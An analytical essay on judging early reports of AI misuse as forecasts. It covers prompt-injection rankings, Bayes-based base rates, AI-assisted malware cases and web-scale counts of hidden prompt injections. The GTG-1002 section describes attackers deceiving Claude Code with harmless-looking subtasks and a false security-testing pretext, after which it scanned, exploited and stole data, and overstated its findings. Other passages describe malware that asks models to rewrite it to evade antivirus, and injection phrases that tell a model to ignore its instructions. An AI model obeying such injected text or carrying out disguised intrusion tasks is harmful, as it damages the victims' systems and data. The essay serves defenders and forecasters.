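# Reading rare early attacks as forecasts of AI misuse

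## What an early attack signal is and what it can forecast

AI misuse covers attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI. A new technique of either kind tends to surface in a handful of reports, such as a researcher's demonstration or a security firm's description of one intrusion. Defenders then have to decide how much to spend on something that has hardly happened yet, and forecasters have to judge whether the reports mark the start of a trend. This is hard to judge because many techniques that work in a demonstration never catch on among attackers.

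Experts can rank a risk first even when other risks have more recorded incidents. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation whose rankings of software risks help developers set priorities. In August 2026, it published the third version of its top ten for applications built on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT (OWASP, 2026). Practitioners put prompt injection first, as they had in both earlier versions. In a prompt injection, text that the model reads changes its behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. In the indirect form, an attacker hides instructions in content such as a web page or an email, and the AI system reads them while working for someone else. Coker (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that, according to OWASP, prompt injection would not have made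 the top ten on raw incident numbers.

This was the first edition to use incident data. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that his team had gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote still carried three quarters of the weight because the project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to outweigh the judgment of hundreds of people in the field.

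Why would the top-ranked risk leave so thin a trail? One reading is that attackers rarely use prompt injection, because it is hard to do reliably or does not pay. The other is that they use it a good deal and the record misses it, because defenses stop the attempts, victims fail to notice, or nobody reports what happened. OWASP takes the latter view: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary, quotes the project's name for this, the "defense effect". (Wilson also works for a security company, Exabeam, according to OWASP's own announcement. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but people who sell defenses have a reason to like it.)

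There are independent reasons to suspect that the record of attacks is incomplete. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, note that many attacks on AI go unreported or are discovered only after deployment. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026), a review of published attacks, says its sample may be biased because skilled attackers may never disclose their successes. Incident databases have other gaps.

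The way cases are classified could also explain part of the mismatch. Prompt injection is a method, whereas several other entries on the list describe what went wrong. If a hidden instruction makes an assistant leak customer records, a classifier could reasonably file the case under "sensitive information disclosure", which ranks second. The method is also hard to recognise from a short record. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) identify nine dimensions along which prompt injections differ. They observe that the same instruction can be an attack in one setting and a legitimate request in another, depending on what the user wanted and what the system's policies allow.

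### What counts as an attack

An exploit is a technique or tool for taking advantage of a flaw in a system. *Evaluating the Performance of Twitter-based Exploit Detectors* (2020), a study of exploit forecasting, separates proof-of-concept exploits, written to demonstrate a flaw, from real-world exploits, written to attack someone. A proof of concept has no real victims. An attack is "in the wild" when someone directs it at real systems or places it on the public internet, outside any test.

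The American cybersecurity agency CISA applies this distinction every week because it keeps a catalog of software flaws that attackers are known to have used. Under the rules in CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw qualifies once there is reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. Failed attempts count, including those against a honeypot, a decoy machine meant to attract attackers. Scanning for vulnerable machines, security research and proofs of concept do not count. So whether an attack is "in the wild" depends on the attacker's intent and the setting, not on whether the attack worked.

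The same rule applies to prompt injection with one adjustment, because injected text doesn't have to run any code. Hidden instructions on a public web page are in the wild even if no AI system has ever obeyed them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of the public web, accordingly treats prevalence and effectiveness as separate questions.

A sighting is one reported observation of an attack or attempt in the wild, before anyone has checked it. An attack wave is a sustained rise in the use of a technique by many independent attackers. A single gang that hits a thousand companies in a month is not a wave, because it hasn't shown that anyone else wants the technique. A leading indicator is an observation that is followed by an attack wave more often than not.

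Some job applicants attack an AI system by hiding instructions in their résumés for the language model that screens candidates. Other attacks use AI, and Krawczyk and colleagues give the example of criminals who generate phishing messages that imitate official correspondence. The two call for different forecasts because the résumé attack can grow only as fast as employers hand screening to AI, whereas an AI-written phishing message can reach anyone with an inbox. The phishing is also harder to count, because recipients usually can't tell that a model wrote the message.

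### Possible, spreading, harmful

A sighting may be evidence about whether an attack is possible, whether it will spread, and how much harm it will do. People often treat these as one question, but the evidence for each is different.

Prompt injection is already known to be possible, so one more demonstration would add almost nothing on that point. Tests using a framework called HouYi found 31 of 36 real applications susceptible, according to the review of attacks on coding assistants. Jason Soroko of the security firm Sectigo told ReversingLabs that a model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so each mitigation lowers the probability of a successful attack without bringing it to zero. In June 2026, OWASP's Ariel Fogel was still calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

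Whether a technique spreads depends on whether attackers choose to use it, and they do not always choose what researchers have shown to be possible. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) sorted the injections that applicants had used. About 60% combined several manipulation techniques, and roughly 28% were naive attempts. The applicants wrote their injections as sentences, and none used the optimization-based attacks prominent in academic work, in which an algorithm searches for a string of text, often gibberish to a human reader, that steers the model. Someone forecasting from the academic literature would have correctly expected attacks on résumé screening but would have expected the wrong kind.

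Harm depends largely on what the compromised system can reach. A manipulated agent with access to files and payments can do more damage than a manipulated chatbot, which may just produce an embarrassing reply. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that if a fooled agent can reach only one record instead of the whole database, "you've turned a breach into a log ..." A technique could therefore become very common without doing much harm, or ruin a few victims while remaining rare.

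It is easy to assume that an attack is spreading because it is possible, and ordinary software flaws show how large that mistake can be. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013) checked which of the 49,599 flaws in the American national database the antivirus company Symantec had seen attackers exploit. Symantec had seen attacks on 2.10% of the flaws that had no public proof of concept and were not in exploit kits, the ready-made attack software that criminals sell to one another. The share was 4.08% for flaws with only a public proof of concept and 75.73% for flaws in exploit kits.

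Allodi and Massacci think proofs of concept predict attacks poorly because researchers write them to collect bounties and show off their skills. A count of demonstrations therefore partly measures how hard researchers are working. A flaw's inclusion in an exploit kit suggests that somebody expects to make money from it. The data are limited, since only 114 flaws appeared in the kits and Symantec's records leave out attacks by individual hackers on particular companies. Attackers also did not need a public demonstration, since the proof-of-concept database contained only 393 of the 1,277 flaws that Symantec had seen exploited.

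CISA likewise says in its guidance that publishing a proof of concept can make exploitation more likely, but does not show that exploitation has happened or will happen.

### Base rates and Bayes' rule

Calculating how much more likely an early signal makes an event starts from a base rate, which is how often that event happens in the relevant population before any new evidence. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, studied 25,159 software flaws that became public between June 2016 and June 2018. They found records of exploitation in the wild within a year for 921 of them, or 3.7%.

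The base rate of exploitation depends on which flaws count as exploited. CISA's catalog held 1,484 flaws at the end of 2025, which *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) puts at under 0.75% of the more than 200,000 public ones. A lower figure is expected because the catalog admits only flaws with reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. But a forecaster's starting estimate would differ about fivefold depending on which of the two base rates they used.

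Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment that new evidence calls for. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the signal if the event is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event is not coming.

In this example, the signal is published exploit code and the event is exploitation within a year. In the data from Jacobs and colleagues, about 40% of the exploited flaws had published code, against about 7.6% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 5.2. Before the signal is taken into account, the odds of exploitation are 921 to 24,238, or 0.038. Multiplying by 5.2 gives odds of 0.198 for a flaw with published code, which is a probability of 16.5%.

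So the signal is informative, but the event remains unlikely. Someone who predicted attacks after seeing the code would have been wrong about five times in six. The mistake comes from considering only the likelihood ratio and ignoring the low prior odds.

The same arithmetic gives a ratio for each of the other signals:

| Signal | Data | Exploited overall | Exploited, given the signal | Likelihood ratio |
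|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public proof of concept, no exploit kit | Allodi and Massacci | 2.6% | 4.1% | about 1.6 |
| Published exploit code | Jacobs and colleagues | 3.7% | 16.5% | about 5.2 |
| Code built into an attack framework | Jacobs and colleagues | 3.7% | 37.1% | about 15 |
| Place in a criminal exploit kit | Allodi and Massacci | 2.6% | 75.7% | about 120 |

The top two rows describe nearly the same signal, but their likelihood ratios differ by a factor of three. The two studies covered different years and relied on different companies to detect exploitation, and a likelihood ratio measured in one population often does not hold in another. Applying either ratio directly to prompt injection would be hard to justify.

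A ratio can support a forecast only if the signal came before the attacks, and a criminal who adds a flaw to a kit may be copying an attack that already works. Symantec's records show whether a flaw was exploited but not when, so much of the ratio of 120 may come from flaws that criminals added to kits after the attacks had begun.

Far more flaws are exploited than lead to a wave of attacks. *Vulnerability Abundance* cites work by the security company Kenna, which found that only 6% of exploited flaws reached widespread exploitation, meaning that they affected more than one organization in a hundred. If that share also held for exploited flaws with published code, which is a crude assumption, about 1% of all flaws with published code would reach widespread exploitation.

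A signal is a leading indicator only if it is more likely to appear when a wave follows than when none does, which means that its likelihood ratio is above one. A signal that catches most real cases can still be a poor indicator if it also raises many false alarms. Allodi and Massacci tested the standard severity score for software flaws the way doctors test a diagnostic. Its sensitivity, the share of exploited flaws that it rated medium or high, was 78.7%. Its specificity, the share of unexploited flaws that it rated low, was only 44.4%. The score therefore gave a medium or high rating to more than half of the flaws that Symantec had never seen anyone exploit, and its likelihood ratio was about 1.4.

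The scarcity of incidents behind OWASP's list has the same problem. The public record should hold few cases whether attackers seldom try prompt injection or defenders stop their constant attempts. The low count is about as probable either way, so its likelihood ratio is close to one and it should barely change anyone's opinion. Invicti therefore goes too far in taking low counts to mean that "the defenses are working", though defenses may well be reducing them.

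Better evidence would come from defenders' own logs and from organizations with weak defenses. If attackers are trying constantly, the logs should be full of blocked attempts, and those organizations should be suffering successful attacks at a noticeably higher rate than the mature teams OWASP has in mind. Wilson's own account is slightly at odds with the defense effect, because he told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, more attacks should be getting past the models, and some should be reaching the databases unless the controls around the models catch nearly all of them.

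## Checking what was seen and how far the attack got

A likelihood ratio applies to a specific signal, so a forecaster has to know what a report describes before adjusting a forecast. In August 2025 the "first AI-powered ransomware" turned out to be a university prototype. Three months later, another attack announced as a first was a spying operation with real victims. The two cases warrant very different adjustments.

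Investigators already draw part of this distinction. In Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), the team that follows attackers for Google listed five malware families with new uses of AI and marked each one "Experimental" or "Observed in operations". Two labels are too few for forecasting, because the second covers a malicious email that nobody opened as well as the theft of a database. A finer scale has eight steps:

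| Step | What has happened | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Laboratory demonstration | Researchers made the technique work on their own systems | A paper or code detailed enough for others to repeat the test |
| 2. Public experiment | Code has left its author's machines, but nobody has aimed it at a victim | A sample that outsiders can examine |
| 3. Attack prepared but not launched | An attacker has a tool and a plan to use it | The tool, plus signs of intended targets |
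| 4. Attempt on a real target | The attacker has sent it against someone's system | An email, a server log or a blocked request |
| 5. Success | The attacker got in, or got the system to misbehave | Records from the victim's systems or the attacker's sessions |
| 6. Harm | Someone lost data, money or service | The victim's confirmation, stolen files or a payment |
| 7. Reuse by unrelated attackers | People with no tie to the first attacker use the technique | Cases with separate operators, preferably from separate investigators |
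| 8. Inclusion in a tool that is sold | Buyers can use the technique without building it | A working product and signs that customers use it |

By CISA's rule, an attack is in the wild from step 4, which hidden instructions planted on a public web page also reach.

The steps can happen out of order, since a criminal can advertise a tool that has never worked on anyone. A case gets the highest step that the evidence supports, and it helps to note who vouches for that evidence. The AI part of an attack needs its own grade. If a gang translates an email with a chatbot and then empties a database with a stolen password, the theft reached step 6 but is weak evidence about AI.

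### PromptLock

Ransomware is malware that locks or steals files until the victim pays. Bloomberg Law's *Flagged AI-Powered Ransomware Was NYU's Work* (2025) reports that on the morning of 26 August 2025, Anton Cherepanov of the Slovak security company ESET found a kind he had never seen, and that ESET announced it the same day. The samples were on VirusTotal, a public service that scans uploaded files for malware. The ransomware, called PromptLock, carried written instructions for one of OpenAI's freely downloadable models instead of finished attack code. The model wrote scripts to search the victim's files, copy them and encrypt them.

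ESET (2025) wrote that it had not seen PromptLock in any attack and thought the malware was a proof of concept or unfinished work. ESET's press release (2025) the next day had a less careful headline, "ESET discovers PromptLock, the first AI-powered ransomware". On 3 September, ESET added an update saying that researchers at New York University had been in touch and that their prototype closely resembled the samples.

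The university confirmed this. In CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed 'PromptLock'*, Md Raz, a doctoral student and lead author of the paper on the prototype, said the team had uploaded the program to VirusTotal during final testing. According to *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, from NYU's Tandon engineering school, ESET learned that the program was NYU's two days after announcing its discovery. ESET's update came eight days after the announcement, and the gap may be the time it took to publish the correction.

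The prototype was a long way from an attack. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the program is already running on the victim's machine. It leaves out how the program would get there, evade security software and spread through a network, and how the criminals would collect the ransom. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* adds that the program won't function outside a laboratory. The prototype was a laboratory demonstration, and its upload moved it to step 2. The OECD filed it as a hazard in its monitor of AI incidents because it had caused no harm (*NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype*, 2025).

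"First" can mean the first attack to happen, the first that anyone detected or the first that anyone published. ESET still calls its samples the first known case of AI-powered ransomware, which is defensible as a statement about what a security company had detected. The researchers make the narrower claim that they believe they were the first to demonstrate a model running a whole ransomware attack. They cite an earlier prototype, BlackMamba, in which a model wrote code for recording keystrokes. But a forecaster wants to know when a criminal first used AI-powered ransomware, and PromptLock provides no evidence about that date.

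The correction also spread poorly. In late November a security adviser, Martin Kraemer, told Assured Intelligence (2025) that PromptLock was "currently in the development and testing phase". Google had used nearly those words about a different program, PROMPTFLUX, so this was probably a mix-up. Anyone who counted AI malware from press coverage that autumn could easily have counted PromptLock, a finished academic project, as criminal malware still in development.

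### PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL

PROMPTFLUX, which Google identified in early June 2025, is a dropper, a program that installs other software on a victim's machine. Its author wanted it to get new versions of its own code from Google's Gemini model, hourly in one variant, so that antivirus programs wouldn't recognise it. But the author had disabled the function that would install the new code, and other features were unfinished. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that the malware could not yet compromise anyone's device or network. Tony Gee, another expert whom Assured Intelligence consulted, doubted the idea itself. He said PROMPTFLUX doesn't work because Gemini doesn't know how to evade antivirus software.

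That puts PROMPTFLUX at step 2, the same as PromptLock. But it is somewhat better evidence about attackers, because somebody outside a university apparently wanted the technique enough to start building it. Some of its files had names like those of ordinary software installers, which is typical of criminals after money.

PROMPTSTEAL, which the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, calls LAMEHUG, got further. Infosecurity Magazine's *New "LameHug" Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* reports that attackers emailed it to Ukrainian government bodies in an attachment that seemed to come from a ministry. Once opened, the malware prompted a Chinese open-weight model for Windows commands to collect system information and copy documents, ran whatever the model returned and sent the results to the attackers. CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered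 Software* links the emails with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services. Google names APT28 without that qualification.

These emails make PROMPTSTEAL at least an attempt on real targets. It may have succeeded, because MITRE, which maintains a public catalog of attackers' techniques, describes the malware taking files from compromised machines. But Google's account doesn't include the number of victims or what they lost, so step 4 is the safer grade. The attackers could also have written such simple commands into the program themselves, so the episode is better evidence that a state group was willing to try AI than that it gained anything from using it.

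Google published its findings on both programs on 5 November 2025. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) presented them as the first known case of hackers using AI-powered malware in a real attack, which was true of PROMPTSTEAL at most. Google called PROMPTSTEAL "our first observation" of such malware in live operations, which is a claim only about what Google had seen. CERT-UA had already reported on PROMPTSTEAL on 17 July. A timeline built from the November headlines would date the event more than three months late, and the program is easy to count twice because it has two names.

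Google also looked for AI tools on sale in English- and Russian-language criminal forums. Sellers advertised almost every notable tool as helping with phishing, and many offered free versions with ads and paid subscriptions with more features. These posts are good evidence that sellers expect demand, but poor evidence that the products work. The advertised functions did not include malware that queries a model while it runs. Infosecurity Magazine reported that a criminal used Anthropic's Claude to develop and distribute several ransomware variants, but ransomware that AI helped to write may contain no AI.

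### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, detected a spying operation that ran largely through Claude Code, its programming agent. The company attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers built a framework that split each intrusion into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and they told Claude it was helping a legitimate security firm with defensive tests. Claude then scanned networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scanning to breaking in.

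The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If a handful means four or five, the group breached about one target in seven. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* is otherwise sceptical, but it opened by stating that the group had breached at least 30, which would overstate the successes about sevenfold.

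Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The company estimated this from the pace, volume and pattern of requests. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. Anthropic's shorter summary puts the human part at perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. (The summary first gave the peak speed as thousands of requests per second. A day later Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.)

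However, the 80 to 90% figure leaves out the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people did this work and that it was the hardest part. He thought the same campaign would have taken a team of about ten without AI. That is a large saving in labor, but for people who already knew how to run an intrusion. They also had to check Claude's output, because it overstated findings and sometimes included passwords that did not work.

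Critics mostly questioned how much AI had added and how anyone could verify it. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same attacker. He added that the techniques were all off the shelf and that existing tools could detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, credited the company for coming forward but said outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler of the Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could.

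According to Anthropic's evidence, the campaign reached step 6 because the attackers took private data from several victims. Anthropic could see the sessions, so it was well placed to know what Claude had done, but it had less insight into what the attackers did elsewhere. It named no victims who might confirm the losses.

Later evidence counts against Tentler's doubt more than Easterly's. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One attacker, a Russian espionage group, targeted more than 20 organizations and had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. Affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used AI agents for nearly all the work of extracting login tokens for more than 40 corporate networks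 in about 34 hours. Free public frameworks now reproduce much of what GTG-1002 had to build.

So the technique has reached step 7. The main weakness is that the evidence for both the first case and the reuse comes from one company, Anthropic, which picked its most notable cases. Microsoft separately described the Russian group's method of stealing data through hotel WiFi, but that supports the existence of the attacks more than it supports Anthropic's account of how much AI did in them.

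Anthropic was careful to call GTG-1002 the first "reported" and first "documented" case, but whether it was first depends on how much autonomy an attack needs to count. In August 2025 the company had already described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations, though people directed that work more closely. Anthropic can also see only what happens on Claude. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely watched American model when it could have used a private one, and suspected that the group wanted to be noticed. Other groups may have used private models, earlier or more often, without anyone outside seeing them.

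### The zero-day of May 2026

A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers use before the software's maker knows of it or has a fix. On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a zero-day exploit that the team believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit was a script to bypass two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source system administration tool. Several prominent criminal groups were planning to use it against many victims at once. Its one large limitation was that the attacker already needed a valid username and password.

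Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped both to find the flaw and to turn it into a weapon. The evidence was in the script, which was full of textbook-style explanatory notes and had detailed help menus and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. A criminal writing by hand has little reason to add teaching notes or invent an official-looking rating, so these are strong clues that a model wrote the script.

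They are much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. Someone who discovered it unaided and then asked a chatbot to write the code would have got much the same script. Google relied more on the type of flaw as evidence of AI discovery. The developer had built in a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, and language models are better than conventional scanners at noticing such errors. This makes AI discovery plausible, but people find such flaws too.

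Accounts of why the attack failed also differ. Google wrote that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) dropped the hedge and described the attempt as "thwarted". According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals' own errors in implementing the exploit probably interfered with its use, which Google's report does not mention. If SiliconANGLE is right, defenders deserve less of the credit, and the criminals were less able to use what AI gave them than the headline implies. Either way, the case belongs at step 3, an attack that criminals prepared but are not known to have launched.

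This was the first such exploit that Google had identified, but an earlier one quite likely went undetected, because Google recognized this one by the notes and the invented score, which a more careful criminal would have deleted. John Hultquist, the team's chief analyst, told SiliconANGLE that for every zero-day traceable to AI "there are probably many more out there". He may well be right, but he gave no count, so a forecaster should treat this as an expert's guess.

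### Discounting the word "sophisticated"

Anthropic called GTG-1002 "highly sophisticated", although the attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A "sophisticated attack"?*, observe that people describe almost every cybercrime this way, and they explain it by incentives. A company that has lost its customers' data wants the attacker to seem unstoppable so that it isn't blamed, and its IT department can use the same story to ask for money. The police can explain why they haven't caught anyone, or take more credit when they do. Security firms sell protection against advanced attacks and need something interesting to publish, and journalists know that readers like a new kind of crime. The description also suits the attackers, who want to impress their peers.

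Collier and Clayton's clearest example is TalkTalk, a British internet provider. After thieves took its customers' details in 2015, the company said that criminals' attacks were "becoming ever more sophisticated". The thieves included teenagers using a method older than they were, and the regulator fined TalkTalk £400,000 for neglecting basic security. Collier and Clayton don't think everyone who calls such attacks sophisticated is being cynical, because many people don't know how ordinary the techniques are.

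The standard for calling something "sophisticated" also drifts. Research on American fraud sentencing found that the share of cases courts treated as sophisticated rose from 2.9% in 2005 to 11.7% in 2013, probably because judges applied the label more loosely. The count of "sophisticated" AI attacks could rise for the same reason.

A victim or vendor would use the word about as readily for a simple attack as for an advanced one, so its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to one. It makes sense to strike it out, along with "unprecedented" and "first", and grade what remains on the eight steps. Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Anthropic had no commercial reason to reveal that Claude invented passwords, and Google could have told a better story by leaving out that PROMPTFLUX couldn't compromise anyone. Both reports also promote AI for defense, so their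 claims about the scale of the threat deserve closer scrutiny.

An attack that looks ordinary can still be important, so it would be a mistake to discount it too heavily. Beaumont's complaint that GTG-1002 used off-the-shelf techniques was a fair criticism of the claim to novelty, but those techniques also make similar attacks more likely to spread, because many more people can assemble an attack from free tools than can carry out one that needs rare skill. Anthropic made this argument in its original report, and ten months later it was describing lone individuals who ran campaigns of the same kind.

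## Measuring how common an attack is on the web

Grading a report shows how far one attacker got, but a forecaster also needs to know how many others are trying. That takes a count of attempts and a measure of exposure, which is how many pages, users or systems the attack could have reached. For most AI attacks, nobody has either number. Indirect prompt injection is the best-measured exception, because people put hidden instructions on public web pages, where researchers can search for them.

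### A search of 1.2 billion pages

The largest search is *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, which Soheil Khodayari and three colleagues published in April 2026. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a free archive of the public web. That half contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, most of which tell a model to ignore its earlier instructions. They added 3,346 results from Shodan and Censys, two search engines for internet-connected machines, which find servers that Common Crawl misses.

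The search produced 31,206 matches. Some could have come from tutorials about prompt injection, so two reviewers checked whether the matching text worked as an instruction to an AI system or only described or quoted one. They labelled similar matches as a group and read unclear ones individually. They confirmed 15,387 matches, or 49%.

The reviewers automatically accepted any match in an HTTP header, a part of a server's reply that browsers don't display. That is reasonable, since hardly anyone would publish a tutorial there, but it means they checked 7,887 instances, about half of the total, less closely than the rest.

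Only the Common Crawl data can give a rate, because the team searched Shodan and Censys only for matching servers. In Common Crawl, 9,676 pages had at least one confirmed injection, or about 8 per million pages. Those pages were on just 285 hosts, or about 11 per million hosts.

The number of people responsible could be smaller still. When the team grouped instructions that differed by only a few words, it got 363 templates, 54 of which covered 95% of all instances. The most common template, a demand for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. Four of the ten most common templates each came from a single host. Another, an instruction to repeat a fixed phrase forever, appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of the 2,042 affected across all three sources. It appeared almost exactly once on each, which suggests one operator or one server configuration that people copied. An attack wave requires many independent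 attackers, and counting instances or hosts doesn't show how many there are.

The instructions also had very different aims:

| Aim | Instances | Hosts | What the text typically asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Random or endless output |
| Protecting data from reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 | No training on the page, no copying of personal details |
| Exposing AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 | A telltale word in any reply an AI writes |
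| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Some other task in place of the current one |
| Promoting a person, product or site | 1,521 | 139 | Praise, citations or only positive reviews |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 | Secrets or the system's own hidden instructions |

(The rows add up to more than 15,387 because one instruction can have several aims.)

The researchers classify disruption as offensive, and data protection and the exposure of AI visitors as defensive. Calling disruption offensive is debatable, because site operators wrote about 80% of the instances into their own pages, and an operator who tells a scraper to print random numbers is probably defending the site too. Most of the rest were in material that outsiders place on a platform, such as job postings, and only 1.4% came from comments and other user posts. Fewer than one instance in a thousand was aimed at stealing data.

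The team then looked up the affected pages in the Internet Archive to see how long the instructions had been there. Of the pages archived a year earlier, 66% already had an injection. The share was 77% six months earlier and 93% three months earlier. These figures do not establish that injections became more common, because the sample contains only pages that had one in October 2025. Pages whose owners removed an injection that summer are missing, so the share would climb towards 100% even if the total had stayed flat. By January 2026, about a third of the injections the team had found in the pages' ordinary HTML elements were gone. Only repeated counts of the whole archive could show whether new instructions outnumber the ones that disappear.

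To test whether the instructions work, the researchers drew 100 distinct ones at random and had 13 models summarize the pages that contained them, with each page in four formats. In 81 of the 5,200 trials, or 1.6%, the model followed the injected instruction. Small open models complied most often, in 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. Closed commercial models complied in 0.6% of trials overall. Plain text is the riskiest format because it strips out the markup a model could use to recognize that the text was invisible to human readers.

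Some of the low figures reflect problems with the trials rather than models resisting the injection. When the models received the server's complete response, about a quarter of the trials ended in an error because the pages were too long for some of the models. An instruction that appears only in a header is also lost when software reduces the page to plain text, so in some trials the model may never have read the injection.

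The compliance rates apply to mostly crude instructions and to a task in which the worst outcome is a bad summary, so we can infer little from them about a scam built around what an agent is already trying to do. The prevalence figure of 8 per million is a lower bound because the search missed pages behind logins and could easily miss instructions in other languages or in disguised wording.

### Why a good detector is usually wrong

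Suppose a company builds a detector that catches 99% of affected pages and wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean ones. That sounds excellent. On the Common Crawl pages it would work out like this:

- Of the 9,676 affected pages, it would flag about 9,580.
- Of the 1.2 billion clean pages, it would flag about 1.2 million.
- So about 0.8% of its alerts would be right, or one in 126.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The prior odds that a page is affected are about 8 in a million, and the detector's likelihood ratio is 990 (99% divided by 0.1%). Multiplying them gives odds of about 0.008 that a flagged page is affected. The likelihood ratio is far higher than any in the earlier table of exploit signals, but the base rate is so low that almost all flagged pages would still be false positives.

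A company that published its raw alerts would report 1.2 million poisoned pages, 125 times the actual number. Its count would also barely reflect a trend, because alerts would rise by less than 1% if the number of real injections doubled.

For half of the pages it flags to be real attacks, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 8 clean pages per million. The keyword search in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* came close, wrongly flagging about 9 per million. Reviewers confirmed 9,676 of the 20,350 Common Crawl pages it flagged, so more than half were false alarms. Sewani writes in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a report for the security company Forcepoint, that such false alarms are hard to avoid because security writers explain the attack with the same phrases attackers use to carry it out.

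Nobody knows how many injections the keyword search missed. Reading a random sample of the unflagged pages would be a slow way to find out, because if the search missed as many injections as it found, a million of those pages would contain only about eight.

The same detector could be useful elsewhere. If one résumé in a hundred contained hidden instructions, 91% of its alerts on résumés would be right. An accuracy figure from a vendor's test set therefore means little unless you also know how common the attack is where the detector will run.

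### Google's 32% rise

In the same month, Google published its own scan of Common Crawl, whose monthly editions hold two to three billion pages each. Google first searched the pages for familiar phrases, then used its Gemini model to assess the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it belonged to the surrounding text. Finally, people reviewed the results.

Many of the injections that survived were harmless pranks, such as an invisible request that AI readers change their tone. Some site owners tried to be helpful by asking AI tools to add context to their summaries. Others wanted AI assistants to recommend their business, or wanted to keep AI agents away. One tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. The malicious category covered data theft and file destruction. Google found few attempts at theft, and its example was apparently a site owner's experiment. It thought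 the destructive commands were unlikely to succeed.

This matches the findings of *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both teams searched the same archive, in different months, for much the same phrases. Both would have missed any instructions that thieves worded differently or put on social media.

Google repeated its scan on several editions of the archive and reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it did not publish the counts. It took the increase as a sign of growing interest among attackers and expected more attacks.

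A relative rise is less sensitive to missed attacks than a single count. If a filter misses nine attacks in ten every month, each count is far too low, but the ratio between two months is still correct. So the 32% rise is some evidence that attacks increased, as long as the filter and the attackers' wording stayed the same.

The 32% rise could mean an increase from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. In the smaller case, if each of the 58 pages had been equally likely to fall in either month, the later month would have had at least 33 of them about 18% of the time. The November count would have to be about 87 or higher for a 32% rise to pass the usual test of statistical significance, which random variation alone passes one time in twenty.

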